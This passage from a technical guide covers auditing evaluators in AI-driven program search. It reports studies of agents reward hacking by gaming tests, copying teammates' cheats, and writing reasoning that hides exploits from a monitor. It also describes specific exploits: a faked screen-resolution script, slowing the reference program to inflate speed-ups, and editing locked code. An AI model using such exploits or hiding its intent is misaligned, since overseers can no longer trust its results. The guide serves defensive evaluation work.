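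Asking a model judge several times and taking the majority vote reduces random mistakes if the votes are independent and each is usually right. But as Lu points out, repeated agreement doesn't establish that a learned judge applies the right standard. Repeated voting is therefore not a substitute for better evidence.

### Agents that edit their own tests

Coding agents often write tests while they work, which helps them find bugs. But it's dangerous to let an agent change the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable. *RewardHackingAgents* (Park and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark of agents that tamper with the calculation of a metric or leak test data into training. One of its defenses is to lock the evaluator. An agent's own tests can guide its revisions, but they shouldn't determine whether its work is accepted.

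The agent also needs a way to report that an official test is wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate had cheated successfully. A search loop that reads only scores would have recorded 84 failures with no indication that the test was faulty.

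### What rejection can't undo

Most of the other models in Vaid's experiments behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, which was nearly always labeled "rejected". In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. The label clearly matters, but other agents can still learn from a rejected program how to pass the test.

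The simplest remedy is to keep the code of rejected exploits out of shared records and prompts. Starting a fresh agent also helps. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. Fresh agents that received only the earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. Warnings worked too, especially before anyone had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a teammate's message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84.

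These experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show how exploits can spread between agents that share work, but not how often this happens in ordinary searches.

Penalizing a behavior can also lead a model to hide it. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a monitor that can detect exploits in coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, agents under strong optimization kept exploiting the tests but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

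This matters most for searches that train the generator as they go. But a search that only selects programs can have a similar problem if its reviewer relies on comments and explanations. The reviewer will exclude programs whose exploits are described there and let programs with undescribed exploits become parents. It is safer to judge what the code does and leave the generator's written reasoning out of the score.

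### Wrongful rejection, appeals and human review

A gate can also exclude good candidates, as noisy first tests do, and the search may never find them again. The safest ground for rejection is a true counterexample, an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. Lu proves that a filter based on such counterexamples never removes a correct program. Lu also tested the filter on small logic programs with eight inputs. After each failure, the verifier returned one input and its correct output, and the search skipped every later program that got any of those inputs wrong. The search found the same correct program as it did without the filter, but called the verifier an average of 10.4 times instead of 1,094.

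The proof holds only if the expected outputs are correct. With a faulty test like Vaid's, the same filter would remove every correct program. Wrongful rejection can also encourage cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty.

Using a model as a reviewer requires more caution because honest programs usually outnumber exploits. Suppose 80 of 1,000 programs are exploits, and a reviewer catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest programs. It flags 72 exploits and 46 honest programs, so 39% of its rejections are wrong. A model's flag is therefore a good reason to hold a program back for a more reliable test, but not to delete it.

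An appeal should include new evidence, such as a run on fresh inputs or in a cleaner environment, because a capable generator may produce a persuasive argument for a bad program. People can read a subset of the rejected programs, starting with those whose scores would have made them finalists, those on which two checks disagree, and a small random sample of the rest. If a check turns out to be wrong, the programs it rejected should run again under the corrected version.

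More testing can't settle a disagreement about the goal. In Park and Choi's pilot, one change removed the step in which users verify their email addresses. The simulator counted 7 more sign-ups, but the model judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified users. Park and Choi count this as a wrongful rejection. A company that wants real customers might also reject the change, so someone who knows what the sign-ups are for should decide.

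## How to audit an evaluator, and when to repeat the audit

An evaluator can pass bad candidates or reject good ones for a whole search without anyone noticing. Most of an audit takes place before the search, and it checks for both errors mainly by running the evaluator on candidates whose correct verdicts people already know.

Before the search:

1. Write down the target quantity and the claim that the score will have to support.
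2. Run known good candidates, including the best human design and, if one exists, a perfect answer. The evaluator should accept them all and rank them sensibly.
3. Run known bad candidates and a do-nothing candidate, such as a program that returns an empty output.
4. Plant faults. Break good programs, each in one specific way, and count how many the evaluator catches.
5. Give the evaluator's source code to a person or AI agent who had no part in writing it, and ask for a high score without doing the task.

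During the search:

6. Read the program whenever the score jumps or comes close to a theoretical limit.
7. From time to time, run the current best on validation workloads and compare its gain there with its gain in the search.

After the search:

8. Read the winner's code.
9. Rerun the winner on another machine with a clean copy of the evaluator.
10. Trace the reported score back to the exact program, evaluator and workloads.

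### Candidates with known answers

A do-nothing candidate is a useful control and takes only minutes to write. The empty agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by a real agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues also found that WebArena, a test of web browsing, used an AI judge that accepted an empty reply whenever the expected answer was "N/A". Another useful control is an agent that prints the whole database, because it passes any check that only searches the reply for a phrase.

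Scoring a perfect answer can expose a faulty metric. One task in *AgentDiscover* is to remove noise from a signal. The exact clean signal scores 0.727. The best programs from five search systems all scored higher, between 0.729 and 0.795, because the metric rewards smoothness and penalizes the clean signal's oscillations.

Testing known bad candidates exposed simpler faults. The original evaluator for the same task didn't check the output's length, and a "signal" of two samples scored 0.926. On the table-reordering task, a program that discarded the table and returned copies of one constant row scored 0.994, while the best legitimate program scored 0.737.

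Trial runs with real agents can also expose flaws in an evaluator. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, one goal was to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed this test every time. The agents could reach the server directly, without attacking the application. Blocking that route lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points.

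### False acceptance and false rejection

Two rates summarize the results of an audit:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{bad candidates accepted}}{\text{bad candidates tested}}, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{good candidates rejected}}{\text{good candidates tested}}$$

Suppose an auditor tests the original transaction-scheduling evaluator, which checked only for repeated transactions, and then tests it again with a completeness check. The numbers here are invented.

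| Control candidates | Tested | Accepted by the original | Accepted with the new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct schedulers | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Schedulers that repeat a transaction | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Schedulers that leave transactions out | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **False acceptance rate** | | 15/30 = 50% | 0/30 = 0% |
| **False rejection rate** | | 1/20 = 5% | 1/20 = 5% |

The overall rate of 50% depends on which faults the auditor chose. The rates for each kind of fault, 0% and 100%, are more useful because they show which check is missing.

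If the faults were a random sample, a result of 0 out of 30 would still be consistent with a false acceptance rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 0.1% can be too high for a search. If the search produces 1,000 bad programs, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, and if its score is inflated, it may well be ranked first. Planted faults are therefore good for finding missing checks but can't show that none is missing, so the audit continues during and after the search.

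### A cache policy that discarded nothing

A repair from 2026 shows several of these steps. When an LLM reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache that takes up a lot of GPU memory. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes searches for programs that choose which tokens to drop from the cache. In the full test, each program had to drop 88% of the tokens, and its score was the model's accuracy on a set of long-prompt tasks.

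Two of four searches produced programs that scored 95.6. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache, and the best earlier methods scored about 70 with the reduced cache. It is suspicious for a program to discard 88% of the data and lose almost no accuracy, so the researchers checked which tokens the two programs kept and found that both kept all of them.

The LLM's edit had dropped `[-k:]`, the code that selects the last $k$ items of a list. Each program gave every token a score and then called `argpartition`, which returns all the token positions, reordered so that the $k$ highest-scoring ones are at the end. Without `[-k:]`, the edited version returned every position. With 100 tokens and a budget of 12, the original returned 12 positions and the edited version returned 100. The surrounding code kept every token it was given, and the evaluator never counted them.

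The researchers added a check at every stage of evaluation that the program returns exactly as many positions as the budget allows, with no repeats and none out of range. A program that fails now counts as invalid rather than low-quality. They then restored the missing `[-k:]` in both programs, which the faulty evaluator had scored the same, and tested them again. One scored 68.2, about as good as existing methods, and the other scored 27.0, which is nearly useless.

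The evaluator requires an exact count only from programs that choose tokens one at a time. Other programs keep or drop whole blocks of tokens, so their totals vary slightly. For these programs, the evaluator requires valid, unrepeated positions, and the same number of them for every prompt in a batch. A program that kept every token could meet those conditions unless other code limits how many blocks it keeps. An upper limit on the total would rule this out.

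The same fault appeared in a search of 1,500 rounds, in which programs had to drop 83% of the tokens. The starting program put the selection code outside the region the LLM was allowed to edit. By round 1,073, the best program had a sensible scoring rule and an accuracy of 90.7. In round 1,264, a new program reached 95.6, again level with the full cache, because the LLM had removed `[-k:]` from the locked code. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers that separate locked code from editable code, and its standard prompt did not mention them. The researchers discarded this program and reported the one from round 1,073.

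The paper doesn't state whether the new count was active during that search. If it was, it should have rejected the program whichever part of the file the LLM had changed. The researchers propose rejecting any edit outside the markers and also checking for outputs that keep everything. Both are worth having because the edit limit prevents only one cause of the fault, while the output check catches the fault whatever its cause.

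Testing the evaluator on a do-nothing control, here a program that drops no tokens, would have exposed the missing check before any of these searches. The original evaluator would have given that program a nearly perfect score.

### AI agents as attackers

Planted faults cover only what the auditor thinks of, so it helps to have someone else attack the evaluator. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three leading AI models to pass tests without doing the tasks. The models could not see the test code, yet at least one succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent instead replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

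Zhong and colleagues repair such evaluators by running three AI agents in a loop. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, and it may read the evaluator's code. A fixer then changes the evaluator to block the successful attack. A solver does the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. Fixers working on different tasks can share their repairs.

The table shows what share of attempts by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, each evaluator accepted. For some attacks, the model received a description of a known exploit as a hint. The KernelBench figures come from one task, but all the tasks in that part of the benchmark use the same evaluator. The Terminal Bench figures cover 77 of its command-line tasks.

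| Evaluator | Attacks with hints | Attacks without hints | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| KernelBench, after the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench, after relaxing two defenses | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, original | 50% | 39% | 76% |
| Terminal Bench, after the loop | 39% | 17% | 65% |

The second row shows why an audit has to measure both kinds of error. The repaired KernelBench evaluator stopped every attack, but only because it rejected every candidate. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so nothing failed when the fixer blocked the function. In one round the fixer noticed the problem and narrowed the block, and the evaluator accepted 94% of honest attempts. In later rounds the fixer copied the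 broad block back from other tasks. Known good candidates should therefore include several solutions that work in different ways.

Terminal Bench had an AI solver, but its acceptance rate for honest attempts still fell by 11 points. Some of the honest attempts were probably wrong, so not all of the 35% that failed were false rejections.

The 0% success rate for attacks on KernelBench shows that the repairs stop a varied set of known attacks, including those of a model stronger than the one in the loop, but the evaluator may still have loopholes. Gemini wrote its attacks once, and the researchers ran the same programs against each version of the evaluator, so Gemini could not adapt to the repairs. An attack also counted as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12 times, so a false speed-up of 5 times would not count. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when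 the researchers stopped the loop after 14 rounds.

Access to the source code made a large difference. One hacker saw that the speed-up was the reference program's time divided by the candidate's. It found the reference program in memory and slowed it down, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No hacker found this attack in 49 attempts without the source code. In a version of the loop with neither source access nor shared repairs, the success rate of hinted attacks fell only from 62% to 52%.

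### Reviewers that look for inconsistencies

An attacker looks for ways to pass, so it tends to miss faults that make good candidates fail. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use AI models to look for contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and software environment. In one task, the instructions asked for molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the script looked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

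The method found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed them all. On 50 tasks from a second benchmark, five models together found 83.3% of the 24 faults that experts had identified independently. That audit cost less than $15. The models also reported other possible faults, but nobody established how many were real, so a person still has to check each report.

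AlphaEvolve users have a similar tool, a critique agent that compares the setup with a list of known ways to game an evaluator before a search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments, reports that the agent was effective at finding common problems, though it gives no detection rate. New exploits still appeared often during searches. In one search, the system defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The mathematicians usually ran a short search first, looked at what it exploited, and corrected the evaluator before starting a search lasting days. A short trial search is a good addition to the audit because it tests the evaluator against the actual generator.

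### HackDetect and its model judge

Shao and colleagues developed HackDetect to audit runs that have already finished. It works from the saved task description, the agent's actions, the submitted work and the scoring record:

1. Work out what the task was meant to test, what the agent was allowed to use and what should have stayed hidden.
2. Select suspicious events from the record, such as a read of a private file. This step favors catching too many over missing some.
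3. Have an AI judge examine each event. To call a score misleading, it must establish that the protocol exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the result earned credit. If the evaluator itself was at fault, as with the empty submission that got full marks, the agent need not have used anything.
4. Check that every piece of evidence the judge cites exists in the saved files.
5. If a fair comparison score exists, calculate the Mislead gap, the amount by which the shortcut inflated the score. The judge plays no part in this step.

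HackDetect flagged 431 of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. Of the flagged runs, 331 came from Frontier Science, a set of research questions on which agents often found the source paper and copied its answer. The flagged share was 67.0% there and 66.7% on AutoLab, but no more than 21.7% in any other group. An overall rate would mean little because five of the groups contained only runs that already looked suspicious. The five measured Mislead gaps, from 0.45 to 1.00, show how large the damage can be but don't indicate its typical size.

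Shao and colleagues tested the judge on 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labeled. It flagged 29 of the 38 runs that copied a source (76%), 2 of the 12 honest runs, and none of the 3 that answered from memory. Since the judge missed nine copied runs and wrongly flagged only two honest ones, the 67.0% figure may be too low.

Of the judge's 31 flags, 29 were right, a precision of 94%. That figure depends on how common copying was in the sample. If only 5% of runs used a shortcut and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. But the false alarm rate clearly varies, because the judge flagged none of the 820 runs in five other groups. On a small set from one of those benchmarks, its verdicts matched all 21 human labels, including those for agents that had opened a hidden file but not used it.

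HackDetect's default judge, GPT-5.5, had also produced some of the Frontier Science runs. It flagged 65.0% of its own runs and 69.7% of those from another model, Kimi-k2.6. That difference could be chance, so there is no clear sign that the judge favored its own work. The judge is good enough for choosing which runs a person should read first. Before relying on its flag rates for a new task, an auditor should label a few dozen runs by hand, including plenty of honest ones.

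### What should trigger a new audit

Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agents, surrounding software or scoring. Not every change requires all ten steps.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A stronger generator, or one with new tools | The independent attack and a short trial search |
| Any change to the evaluator | All the control candidates and planted faults |
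| New workloads | The controls, plus a check that old shortcuts no longer work |
| New hardware, libraries or outside services | Known good candidates and the baseline |
| An implausible gain | A reading of the program, then a planted fault based on whatever it exploited |

New workloads don't necessarily remove an old shortcut. If candidates can read the folder that holds the expected answers, they can still read it after the answers are replaced.

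Changes outside the evaluator are easy to miss, and they often cause false rejections. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke because real websites changed their addresses, layout or functions. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. Running a known good solution to each task every week would have revealed each break within a week.

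The controls should run automatically whenever someone edits the evaluator, like software tests. That would have caught the KernelBench regression, in which an earlier fix was lost. The independent attack takes more work and can wait for a new generator or a major change.

### Frozen and repaired evaluators

Freezing an evaluator keeps its scores directly comparable over time. Repairing it whenever someone finds a fault makes later scores more accurate but no longer comparable with earlier ones, and repairs can introduce new faults. But a search will probably keep exploiting a known loophole until someone fixes it, and comparable scores are of little use if they all measure the wrong thing.

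On the signal task, *AgentDiscover* repaired the length check, because without it an output that wasn't a solution could win. It kept the metric that scores smooth signals above the true one, to keep its scores comparable with earlier work. That is fair for comparing search systems on an established task, but the scores shouldn't be used as evidence of how well a program recovers real signals. Reporting a second metric alongside the old one could provide that evidence and preserve the comparison.

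A sensible rule is to freeze the evaluator for the length of a search and interrupt the search only for a fault that could change the winner. Janus offers a partial way around the choice, since it revises only its cheap scoring programs and leaves the final measure fixed. When a repair can't wait:

1. Pause the search and give the repaired evaluator a new version number. Keep the old version, so that anyone can reproduce the earlier scores.
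2. Run all the controls on the new version, and add the exploit that revealed the fault to the permanent set.
3. Rescore the baseline, the current best and every stored program that could become a parent. Otherwise, programs with inflated old scores will keep beating new ones.
4. If the fault may have caused false rejections, run the rejected programs again too.
5. Record the version next to every score, and never rank scores from different versions together. If earlier publications used the old version, report both scores.

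Rescoring a 100-round search takes 100 evaluations and no new LLM calls, so it usually costs less than the search did. Sometimes an old program can't get a meaningful new score. The two cache programs, for example, were invalid under the new check, and the 68.2 and 27.0 belong to versions that the researchers had corrected by hand. A report should make clear that the corrected versions are different programs from the originals.

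Rescoring also can't undo the influence of the faulty scores on the search, so comparing search methods requires new searches. *AgentDiscover* therefore reran all the competing systems on the corrected signal task. ShinkaEvolve's score fell from 0.817 to 0.764, while OpenEvolve's rose from 0.642 to 0.729. A stricter length check can't raise the score of an unchanged program, so OpenEvolve's gain must come from the new search. With one run per system, that gain may be partly luck.
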